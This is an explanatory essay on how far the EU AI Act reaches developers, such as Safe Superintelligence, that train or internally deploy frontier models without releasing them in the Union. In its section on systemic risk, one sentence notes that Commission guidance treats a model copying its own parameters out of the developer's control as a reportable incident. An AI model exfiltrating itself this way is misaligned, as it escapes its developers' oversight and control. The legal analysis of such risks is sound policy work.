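# Reach of the EU AI Act over developers that place no model on the EU market

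## What the AI Act asks of model developers, and the laboratory that releases nothing

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has since August 2025 imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the Union. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many products; the large language models behind today's chatbots are the usual example. The duties begin when a company places its model on the Union market. That trigger seldom causes difficulty, because a company that spends heavily on a model normally wants to sell it. But what can European regulators require of a company that trains a model as powerful as any on sale and offers it to nobody, whether through a chatbot, a download or paid access?

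The wording of the AI Act gives regulators very little authority over a company that only trains and tests a model. Their authority is less certain once the company uses the model for its own research, hires people in the Union, takes on European partners or sells another model there. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, also reads "placing on the market" more broadly than the words alone suggest, and no court has yet decided whether that reading is right.

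### A law about products

The Act grew out of European product-safety law, which covers things like toys, lifts and medical devices. Those rules take effect when a product reaches the market, so a toy maker can build dangerous prototypes in the workshop without breaching them. The Act's scope reflects this origin. *Article 2*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces with its recent amendments, covers importers, distributors and product manufacturers as well as the developers and users of AI. The same article leaves existing product-safety law in place, and an amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where certain requirements for high-risk AI may yield to a product law that already protects people equally well.

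Imposing duties only at release makes sense for toys, since a prototype in a locked workshop can hurt very few people, but it makes less sense for a frontier model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules, developers of the most capable models must assess risks that stem from a model's development, and must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft. A thief can also steal an unreleased model, yet the duty to guard against theft falls on "providers", and on the ordinary reading a company becomes the provider of a model by releasing it.

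### The words that decide who is covered

The Act's articles contain its binding rules. The recitals, numbered explanations in the preamble, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. This distinction matters because the Act's most direct statement about a developer that uses its own model inside its own business is in recital 97.

The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a working product or tool that contains one or more models together with interfaces, permissions and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a language model, which generates its answers.

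To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a firm in Oregon builds an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. The firm *places* the app *on the market* when it first offers it to customers in the Union, which can happen only once. *Making available* covers any commercial supply of the app to people who will distribute or use it in the Union, even free of charge, so it also includes offering the app through a second app store a year later. The firm is the app's *provider* because it developed the app and put it on the market under its own name. It would still be the provider if a contractor had written all the code. A restaurant in Lyon that uses the app to check its deliveries is a *deployer*, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a family using the app on a walk is not a deployer.

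*Putting into service* can happen without a shop. A hospital in Denmark that writes its own program for planning nurses' shifts, and starts to use it, has put an AI system into service, because the term includes a provider's own use of a system in the Union for its intended purpose. (The term also covers direct supply to a deployer for first use.)

The Act can apply to an AI system that nobody sells, but its wording for models is narrower. Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The definition of a provider has the same gap. On a literal reading, a company that develops a model and keeps it to itself is not the provider of that model, so the model duties do not apply to it. The drafting is not quite consistent, though, because the exemption for scientific research in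 Article 2(6) refers to AI models "put into service".

Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers wherever they are, so a Californian company that sells access to its model in Paris has the same duties as a French one. The Act also applies to deployers in the Union, and to providers and deployers elsewhere when people in the Union use the output of their AI system. Because these two extensions concern systems, they may cover a tool that a laboratory has built around its model, but they do not impose the duties that apply to models.

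The Commission's broader reading comes from its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's summary, a model can reach the market through a download, a cloud service, an application with the model inside it, or an API, which is a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Those routes are uncontroversial, but the summary also includes models that a company uses for internal processes, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union. Lawyers disagree about how much laboratory work this covers. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A company would still be unwise to ignore the Guidelines, because the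 Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

### What a provider has to do

The duties come in two tiers, and which tier applies depends mostly on how much computation was used to train the model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As a guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large dataset. A model above that threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough.

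The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times higher. The Act presumes that a model above it has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, which makes it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model. Systemic risk here means the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

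| Provider of | Main duties | Apply from | Commission can enforce from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model (Article 53) | Keep technical documentation for the AI Office; give information to firms that build on the model; follow a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| A systemic-risk model (Article 55, on top of the above) | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; secure the model and its infrastructure | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |

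Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For all other providers, the first year of leniency is over. During that year, the AI Office had promised to treat signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment. Providers can still use the Code to show that they meet their duties, or they can persuade the Commission that their own measures are adequate. Models under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork in the first row, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary, and the exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. A company that modifies another company's model takes on provider duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the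 modification.

The Act imposes two further duties outside Articles 53 and 55. A provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative there before it places its model on the market. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider can use the notification to argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from its training compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties for systemic-risk models apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

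Of the listed duties, notification comes closest to covering an unreleased model, because the two-week period can start during training. The European Commission writes that providers must notify it "when developing" such a model, but elsewhere on the same page it says the duty concerns models "to be placed on the EU market". That description fits a company that intends to sell in Europe later, but it is hard to see how it fits one that doesn't intend to sell anywhere.

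### Safe Superintelligence

At least one well-funded company has said it intends to release nothing for the time being. Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe AI that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* reported at the launch that he would build no products along the way. In August 2025, the company still described itself on its website as having "one goal and one product", and presented its freedom from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure as an advantage for safety.

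Investors have accepted these terms. Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025) record a first $1 billion in September 2024 from firms including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company raised about $2 billion more in 2025 at a valuation of $30 billion, six times that of September 2024. The chip maker Nvidia took a stake in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, described Safe Superintelligence as having no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. Neither company disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist for a figure of $5 billion from Nvidia and $8 billion in all, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary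 language model* puts the total at $7 billion.

Other young laboratories are in a similar position, though less deliberately. The Economist, as cited by Singh, counted 29 new research laboratories that had raised $23 billion between them over two years, and fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial. Most of the rest presumably hope to, but a regulator who waits for their first products may wait a long time.

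As far as outsiders can tell, Safe Superintelligence has kept to its plan of releasing nothing until it reaches superintelligence. The best evidence against this came in late August 2026, when Globes reported a claim by Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor, that the company would launch its first language model within days. The article also repeated speculation that people close to Sutskever were already testing a model in secret. No release had been reported by early December. Sutskever's views may have shifted a little. Distill Intelligence's headline list, *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates*, quotes him as placing "more importance on AI being deployed" than he used to. The quotation is a fragment of an interview and gives no release date, but it suggests that the company could reverse its policy before it reaches superintelligence.

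The company has no known presence in the EU. It calls itself American and lists offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and news coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no European office. Its staff grew from about 20 people in early 2025 to more than 50 by August 2026. JNS repeats the Journal's account that the company discourages employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles and requires job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a signal-blocking box, before they enter the office. With so little information public, EU officials would have trouble learning what a laboratory like this has trained unless it told them.

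Its training compute is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of its models has crossed 10^25 FLOP. When Nvidia invested, the company announced that it would multiply its compute by ten within twelve months, as Dina reported, but the starting figure is undisclosed. The company could probably afford to train a model of that size. If one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run, 10^25 operations take around seven million chip-hours. At two or three dollars an hour, that would cost about $14 million to $21 million, a small fraction of what the company has raised.

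The compute threshold may also be the wrong test for Sutskever's company. He has told associates that he is not using OpenAI's methods and has found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS, which quotes the Journal. If he is right, his company could match the most advanced models with much less computation. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP would then not apply, and the Commission would have to designate the model based on its capabilities. To do that, it would first need to know that the model existed.

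## A laboratory outside the Union that only trains and tests its model

Suppose a company in California trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, five times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and tests it in its own building. The company has no staff, customers or partners in the Union, and nobody there has ever read the model's output. The AI Office almost certainly has no power over this company. Most of the reasons are straightforward, but one of the relevant exclusions has a gap for a developer that never intends to release anything.

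### Why the Act does not apply

The Californian company has not supplied its model to anyone, so it has placed nothing on the Union market and falls outside the part of Article 2(1)(a) that deals with models. It has probably built a test rig that gives the model an interface and permission to run code, and the rig and the model together could count as an AI system. Article 2(1)(a) also covers companies that put AI systems into service, but a provider's own use counts only if it takes place in the Union. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change this wording.

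Even if the AI Office found another basis for applying the Act, Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is barely an exception, because the Act starts to apply only when a company deploys a system and Article 2(8) merely confirms that. Pistillo counts use inside the company as deployment, which many lawyers would dispute, but even under his definition a company that only trains and tests its model has not deployed it.

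Pistillo is less sure which activities Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. Developers usually begin with small experiments, go on to pre-training (the large training run that gives a model its general abilities) and finish with post-training, which refines the result. He says the exclusion might cover all of these stages or only some. The summary of his memorandum that Apollo Research published, however, places every stage outside the Act. The summary is probably right, since it is hard to see what "development activity" could mean if it excluded training.

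The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on live websites might lose the exclusion for that test. The AI Office would still have to show that the company falls within Article 2(1). A trial on American websites would not bring it within that provision. A trial whose output people used in the Union might, but only the rules for systems would then apply.

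### "Before" a release that never comes

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) has its own exclusion, for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The exclusion is easy to apply to a model with a launch date, which stays outside the definition until the launch. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that its developer will never release, because "before" usually refers to something that is going to happen.

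Perhaps "before" just means "not yet". Every model that a company uses only for research would then fall outside the definition until release, whatever the company planned. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, takes roughly this view. It says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, citing Articles 3(63) and 2(8). The best argument for this reading is that companies change their plans, and a model should not move in and out of a legal definition each time they do. If intentions did matter, a company that planned to sell its model would be exempt during development, while a company that had trained an identical model and planned never to release it would not.

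Alternatively, the exclusion for research, development and prototyping may cover only models on their way to market. Recital 97 gives this reading some support. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, a working paper from April 2025, quotes the recital's explanation that the exclusion concerns models used before release for the "sole purpose" of these activities. The recital adds that a developer must still comply when it places a model on the market "following such activities", which suggests that release is the expected next step. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions narrowly, and lawmakers who wanted to exempt every unreleased model could have written "models not placed on the market". It would also be understandable to treat a developer that intends to keep its model in-house more strictly, since regulators may never get to examine that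 model, whereas they will eventually get to examine one intended for sale.

That last argument is a good reason to change the law, but weak evidence of what the law currently means. Article 3(63) describes a model as general "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so its drafters seem to have had marketed models in mind throughout. For a company that only trains and tests its model, "not yet" is the better reading. A court could still disagree. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the general editor of the academic commentary for which Pistillo wrote his memorandum, says that many of the Act's most important provisions on frontier AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

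The disagreement makes little difference to the developer's duties. Even if the withheld model is a general-purpose model, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on its provider, and a company that has released nothing in the Union is not a provider on the ordinary reading. The disagreement would mainly affect the Commission's power to designate models. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, as amended in July 2026, the Commission may designate a general-purpose model with systemic risks if it becomes aware of one that nobody has notified. This provision does not mention the market, so the Commission could try to designate the Californian model and add it to the public list of systemic-risk models that it must keep. Designation would draw attention to the model, but the resulting duties would not apply to anyone.

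### Can an unused model pose a systemic risk?

Designation would also raise the question of whether the model presents a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The definition in Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu prints with the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, requires a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public interests such as health and security. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the firms that build on a model and on to their customers.

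A model that nobody outside the laboratory has used has no reach, so it can meet the definition only through foreseeable harm, most plausibly as a result of theft. If criminals copied the model's parameters and sold them, the model could end up in products and attacks across Europe even if its developer had never had a European customer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents that providers must report, including cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

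The company's lawyers would reply, with some justification, that stealing a model does not create a value chain. The definition uses commercial terms, and a hospital that loses its records to a stolen model is not harmed through the Union market in the usual sense. But the definition requires only that the risk *can* spread in this way, and a thief who supplies other businesses would create a value chain of sorts. According to Recital 111, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release, so the Commission would be judging the Californian model on less evidence than it has for any model on sale.

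The formal test for classifying a model is based on its capabilities, which the Act presumes from training compute, and makes no reference to users. A provider can challenge the presumption by pointing to the model's "specific characteristics", but being kept inside a laboratory is not a characteristic of the model. The European Commission also does not accept a provider's risk-reduction measures as grounds for exempting a model, and keeping a model in-house looks very much like such a measure.

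The company would do better to argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, though it would have to supply the evidence. The Commission makes that comparison at the time of notification and expects the standard to rise as capabilities improve. It will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count against the company, but poor benchmark results would help.

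### The two-week notification

A company that wants to sell a model in Europe has to notify the European Commission early if the model will cross the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 gives the company two weeks, which can start when it "becomes known" that the model will cross the threshold. Companies normally know this in advance because they reserve computing power long before they use it. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A company that settles on 5 × 10^25 FLOP in January should notify the Commission in January, even if the run starts in February.

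The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it, including any approximations. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent, so if the estimate is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure may be between 3.5 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute during and after training, in case later work raises the total above it.

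The case for applying these rules to a developer with no release planned begins with the notice deadline, which depends only on compute. The notice is often due before training starts, so "provider" in Article 52 cannot be limited to companies that have already released the model. The wording about "developing" a model, quoted earlier, also appears on a help page about the European Commission's new enforcement powers.

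This argument proves only that Article 52 covers companies that plan to place a model on the market. Recital 112, in the copy published by Hannes Snellman, says that notification helps the AI Office "to anticipate the placing on the market" of systemic-risk models, and if a company plans no release, the Office has nothing to anticipate. The passage in the Guidelines that comes closest to settling the question covers companies that were training a model, or planning to, when the duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission expected a notification from those that were training "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its general instructions on notification do not repeat this condition, but nothing in them suggests that the Commission expects notification from a company that does not plan to release its model.

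The Californian company therefore does not have to notify. An undecided company is less secure, because officials could look for evidence of its intentions in investor presentations or hiring plans. Safe Superintelligence, for example, describes itself as having one product, so it presumably intends to release something one day. But if it trains a model in 2027 as a step towards that product, with no plan to release the model itself, it would be hard to argue that it is training with a view to the Union market.

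### If the company later changes its mind

Now suppose the Californian company decides in 2030 to sell access to its model in the Union. The dates below are invented and are based on a training run that takes 150 days at a steady pace.

| Date | What the company does | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Budgets 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run, with no release planned | No notification; a company planning a Union release would have until 25 January |
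| 1 February 2027 | Starts the large pre-training run | The model's lifecycle begins, but this matters only if the company releases the model |
| 3 March 2027 | Passes 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the way through | No duty yet, although the model now meets the compute test for systemic risk |
| 1 July 2027 | Finishes the run and starts refining and testing the model | Article 2(8) still excludes the work |
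| 3 June 2030 | Decides to launch in the Union | Notification, which a cautious company would send by 17 June |
| Before launch | Prepares for release | Representative in the Union, model evaluation, documentation, copyright policy and training summary |
| 1 October 2030 | Launches in the Union | All provider duties apply, and the AI Office can investigate and fine |

The notification date in June 2030 is a guess, because the Act does not address this case. The model crossed the threshold in March 2027, so a strict official could call the notice more than three years late. The company would answer that it had no duty to notify until it decided to sell in the Union. The European Commission gave companies already training in August 2025 two weeks from the day the duties began to apply, and the obvious equivalent here would be two weeks from the decision to launch.

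Some of the duties that begin at launch concern information about training, and these clearly reach back to 2027. The technical documentation must describe how the company trained and tested the model and include its evaluation results. The public summary of training content must follow a template that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). If the company doesn't record in 2027 where the data came from, it will struggle to produce an accurate summary in 2030.

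Other duties concern the company's conduct, such as assessing risks, securing the model and respecting copyright. It is harder to say whether these apply before the model's release. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and that providers must assess systemic risks and apply their copyright policy throughout the lifecycle. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as its release and use. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act (2024) calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Pistillo cites similar language to show that once the Act covers a model, its provider's duties extend to the period before release.

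Yet Article 2(8) excludes that period. If the Act did not apply to the company's research in 2027, it is hard to see how the company could have breached it by failing to assess risks that year. A court could resolve the conflict by holding a provider responsible for the model's whole history once the model launches. It could also decide that the provider only has to meet its obligations by launch, which would fit the wording of Article 2(8) better. Both readings would often require the same work. A company can evaluate the model thoroughly and improve its security in the summer of 2030, but it cannot undo a theft that has already happened.

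Copyright problems are much harder to repair. EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible text and data for training unless the rightholder has reserved the right, for instance through a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Providers must have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as unsettled whether this duty covers training that took place outside the Union for a model later released there. Under Recital 106, it does, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. It is also unsettled which signals other than robots.txt count as a reservation.

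If the duty does apply to earlier training, a Californian company that ignored reservations in 2027 cannot fix the problem with paperwork in 2030. It might have to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the material, and both are expensive and difficult. The European Commission has said that it does not require this for models released before August 2025 if the work is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but it has made no such promise for models trained in 2027.

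A careful company would therefore keep dated logs of its web crawls, including any reservations it found, and a list of every dataset it bought or copied. It would also save its test results and records of security breaches. Its compute accounts would need more detail than a data centre's bill. The Commission's total includes computation used to generate private synthetic data (training material written by another model), even if it is discarded, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. It can leave out computation spent on evaluations and on failed experiments that contributed only lessons for its researchers, so it has to record these separately.

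The company will still need its records of the model's earlier development if it modifies the model before launch. In April 2025, the AI Office proposed that a developer's own modifications could create a distinct model if they were large enough. For systemic-risk models, it would have presumed this when the modifications used more than roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. The final Guidelines dropped this proposal. Anything the developer does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same lifecycle, so a version that the company retrains heavily in 2029 still has a history that starts in February 2027.

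### How much leverage this gives regulators

The prospect of a European launch gives regulators some influence over a company years before they have any power over it. Respecting copyright reservations and keeping good logs is easy during training and hard afterwards, so a sensible lawyer would recommend both in 2027 to any company that might want European customers in 2030. The company could also accept the AI Office's invitation to "close informal cooperation" during training, which the European Commission presents as a way to avoid delays at launch. This influence is strongest over data and records and weaker over dangerous capabilities and security, which the company can put off addressing until shortly before launch with little legal risk.

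The fines are unlikely to worry a well-funded laboratory. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the model rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company without revenue faces a maximum of €15 million. The Californian company would have spent about $70 million to $105 million on computation for this model alone, at the rough prices used earlier for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's power to have a model recalled from the market is a more serious threat, but only to a company that badly wants to sell in the Union. A company that doesn't can launch in other countries and enter the Union later or not at all.

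Waiting to place a model on the EU market can even reduce a company's duties. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP may be among the most advanced in 2027 and unremarkable by 2030. If the company can show, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is no longer among the most advanced, it can avoid the systemic-risk duties and have only the basic ones. By then it would have had sole use of the model for the three years when the model's capabilities were most unusual.

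A company that plans a single release years from now will also probably train several models first. Under the Guidelines, each model's lifecycle starts with its own large pre-training run. If the company builds five generations and releases only the fifth, the duties apply only to the fifth. The Commission would count an earlier model's computation toward the fifth's total if the company had reused that model's parameters or private synthetic data, but that would not require the company to document or evaluate the earlier model separately. If Safe Superintelligence keeps to its plan of releasing nothing before superintelligence, the AI Office may never examine the models the company trains along the way.

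## A laboratory that uses its unreleased model for its own research

The company in California has finished testing its model. It now connects the model to its code, lets it start training runs, and uses the resulting agent to help build the next model. Only the company's researchers use the agent, and they all work in California. Lawyers and AI researchers call this *internal deployment*, the use of a model or system only inside the organisation that developed it. If internal deployment brought the model within the Act, the company would have to evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents to the AI Office, even though it has never had a customer.

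Large laboratories already work this way. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, May 2026 version) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has made training those models more efficient. OpenAI also aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and said that month that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. This is relevant to regulators because the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

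It can be hard to say when testing ends and use begins. Pistillo reads Article 2(8), the exclusion for research and testing, as covering work on a model before its deployment, not research the model does afterwards. But Anthropic gave its staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" while the model was still in training. A developer could describe all of this as testing, but that description becomes less convincing once its engineers keep the code the model writes and use it to build the next model.

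The company might also point to the exclusion in Article 3(63) for models used in research, development or prototyping before release. An agent that writes research code fits the literal wording, because it is used for research. The exclusion more likely concerns research on the model itself, since prototyping means work on a model, but the wording doesn't rule out the company's interpretation.

### What Recital 97 says

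The Act deals with internal use most directly in a few sentences of Recital 97. The ordinary rule is that the duties for models apply "once" a provider places a model on the market. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

This is common sense for a chatbot, because a company that releases one has supplied the model inside it, even if customers cannot obtain the model separately. But a company can also put a system into service by using it itself, so the sentence seems to cover a laboratory's private tools too.

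The next sentence then exempts many of those tools. The duties should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons (people, not companies). A laboratory that uses a model to tidy up old code would normally meet both conditions.

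Under the next sentence, systemic-risk models "should always be subject" to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. This sentence directly follows the exemption for internal processes, so it probably limits that exemption. If so, a laboratory with a systemic-risk model would have no exemption, even if it used the model only to tidy up code. The laboratory's lawyers would emphasise the word "relevant", arguing that an obligation is relevant to a model only when the articles impose it, and that the articles impose these obligations on providers that have placed a model on the market.

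The position of the sentence makes the regulators' reading more natural, but losing an exemption does not bring a model within the Act. The AI Office would still have to show that the company placed the model on the Union market or put a system containing the model into service.

### How the Commission's account changed

The European Commission initially read the sentence about systemic-risk models as a limit on the exemption. In spring 2025, its question-and-answer page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* listed three conditions for keeping an integrated model outside the duties. Two came from Recital 97, and the third was that the model must not be a systemic-risk model. The Commission had already listed all three in December 2024.

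The European Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 treat internal use differently. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to a product or service for third parties or that affects people's rights in the Union. The example does not mention systemic risk. The Commission repeated the two grounds on its page about the Guidelines in April 2026, again without mentioning systemic risk. Pistillo cites a copy of the Guidelines that has a later document number than the July text and still includes the example, so the Commission does not seem to have revised its position.

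| Text | When internal use stays outside the model duties | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 97 (2024) | The process is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for third parties, and affects nobody's rights | "Should always be subject" to the relevant duties |
| Questions and answers (December 2024 and spring 2025) | The same conditions, and the model is not a systemic-risk model | Never exempt as internal processes |
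| Guidelines (July 2025) and the page about them (April 2026) | The process is not essential to a product or service for third parties and does not affect people's rights in the Union | Not mentioned in the example |

The Guidelines also favour the company by considering only the rights of people in the Union, whereas Recital 97 mentions the rights of natural persons without saying where they live. But the Guidelines go further than the recital, which exempts certain internal uses without saying that all others amount to placing a model on the market. The Commission gives internal use that does not meet the exemption's conditions as an example of placement.

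It is unclear whether the Commission has dropped its earlier view on systemic-risk models. The Guidelines say to interpret the examples in line with Recital 97 and to assess each case separately, so the AI Office could still rely on that recital's sentence about systemic-risk models. The company would reply that the Commission adopted the Guidelines after a public consultation and promised to base its enforcement on them. It would also be odd for the Commission to leave out the third condition by accident, since that condition would matter most to the companies with the most powerful models.

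Even the earlier questions and answers did not extend the duties to every unreleased systemic-risk model. The three conditions applied only after a provider had integrated its model into a system and made that system available or put it into service. On the same page, the Commission wrote that the duties affecting development concern models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". It evidently did not think "always" meant that the duties began on the first day of training regardless of the developer's plans.

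### Is research essential to a product?

A laboratory that sells nothing can easily show that its research is not essential to providing a product or service to third parties, because it doesn't provide any. This is less certain if it plans to sell its next model. "Providing" a product most naturally means delivering it, as when a company runs an unreleased model to screen every request from its customers. If the word also covers developing a product, an agent that writes most of the code for a commercial model would probably be essential too.

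AlphaEvolve falls somewhere between these cases. Google says that the agent has made the data centres that serve its customers more efficient, but the company could presumably serve them without it, and "essential" suggests a process that the company cannot do without. A laboratory's research assistant might therefore start out optional and become essential as engineers hand over more of their work to it. Neither Recital 97 nor the Guidelines explains how to tell when that has happened.

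The condition about people's rights could have wider effects, because an agent that collects web pages for the next training run will handle personal data about many Europeans, and a regulator could argue that this affects their rights. But such an effect would not be enough to place the model on the Union market. The Guidelines refer readers back to Article 3, which requires supply for distribution or use "on the Union market", and an example in non-binding guidance cannot remove that requirement. Otherwise, a laboratory could place its model on the Union market just by letting the model prepare training data in California.

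### The argument from integration

Pistillo makes the best case that internal use brings a model within the Act. He argues that a model on its own can't open a file or start a training run, so a laboratory that wants a useful research agent will build the model into a system with interfaces and permissions. When the laboratory starts using that system, it puts the system into service. Under Recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market, and the laboratory must comply with the duties for models.

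On this argument, the Act would not cover a model that nobody has built into a working system, but Pistillo thinks this gap is small because most internal uses require building the model into one. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises his first version, called the narrower interpretation unpersuasive. In the 2026 version, Pistillo adds arguments but leaves the question open.

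The exemption for purely internal processes gives some support to his argument, because lawmakers would have had little reason to exempt certain internal uses if internal use could never lead to duties for models. But the words "in any case" weaken this point, because lawyers often add a sentence worded this way to reassure people who were never covered.

Pistillo mentions the same exemption only in a footnote and does not explain why a research agent would fall outside it. For a systemic-risk model, he could rely on the sentence under which such models are always subject to the relevant duties. For a less capable model, he would have to show that the research was essential to a product or service, or that it affected someone's rights.

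### Article 2 does not mention putting a model into service

Article 2(1)(a) covers both placing systems on the market and putting them into service, but for models the same sentence mentions only placing them on the market. Article 3(11) also defines putting into service only for systems. The drafters could have added a few words if they had wanted internal use of a model to count.

Pistillo suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the drafters may have seen no need for those words because Recital 97 already dealt with integrated models. He also argues that the literal reading would distort enforcement, because the Act would then apply to a company's internal use of a weak, specialised AI system but not to its internal use of a powerful general-purpose model, which could do far more damage.

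The second argument is weaker than it looks. A tool that ranks job applicants is an AI system whether its model is specialised or general-purpose, so the rules for systems can apply either way. Pistillo accepts in a footnote that systems containing general-purpose models could remain covered even if the models did not. The literal reading would remove only the additional duties for models.

Those additional duties matter a great deal for a coding agent. According to the European Commission, the rules for systems depend on how someone uses them, while the rules for models apply regardless of use. An internal coding agent may therefore face few duties as a system, even if it contains one of the most capable models in the world. This is a gap in protection, but it could simply result from lawmakers designing the Act around products.

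### How much a recital can do

Pistillo's argument from integration depends on Recital 97. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), which Pistillo cites, the Court of Justice said that a recital can "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but cannot itself be such a rule.

Elsewhere in his chapter, Pistillo relies on the stricter side of this case law to argue that Recital 109 cannot widen an exemption in the articles. He cites seven judgments: *Nilsson* (1998), *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), *Karen Millen Fashions* (2014), *Puppinck* (2019), *Istituto nazionale della previdenza sociale* (2020), *Caisse d'allocations familiales des Hauts-de-Seine* (2024) and *Secab* (2026). Under these judgments, a preamble has no binding force, so nobody can use it to depart from the articles or to interpret them in a way that clearly contradicts their wording.

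The company would apply the same principle to Recital 97. Pistillo can answer that the recital only explains the phrase "placing on the market", and that this phrase is flexible enough to include an integrated model. Article 3(10) defines making available as a "supply" for distribution or use, and Article 3(11) refers to supplying a system "for own use". The Act's wording therefore allows a company to supply something to itself.

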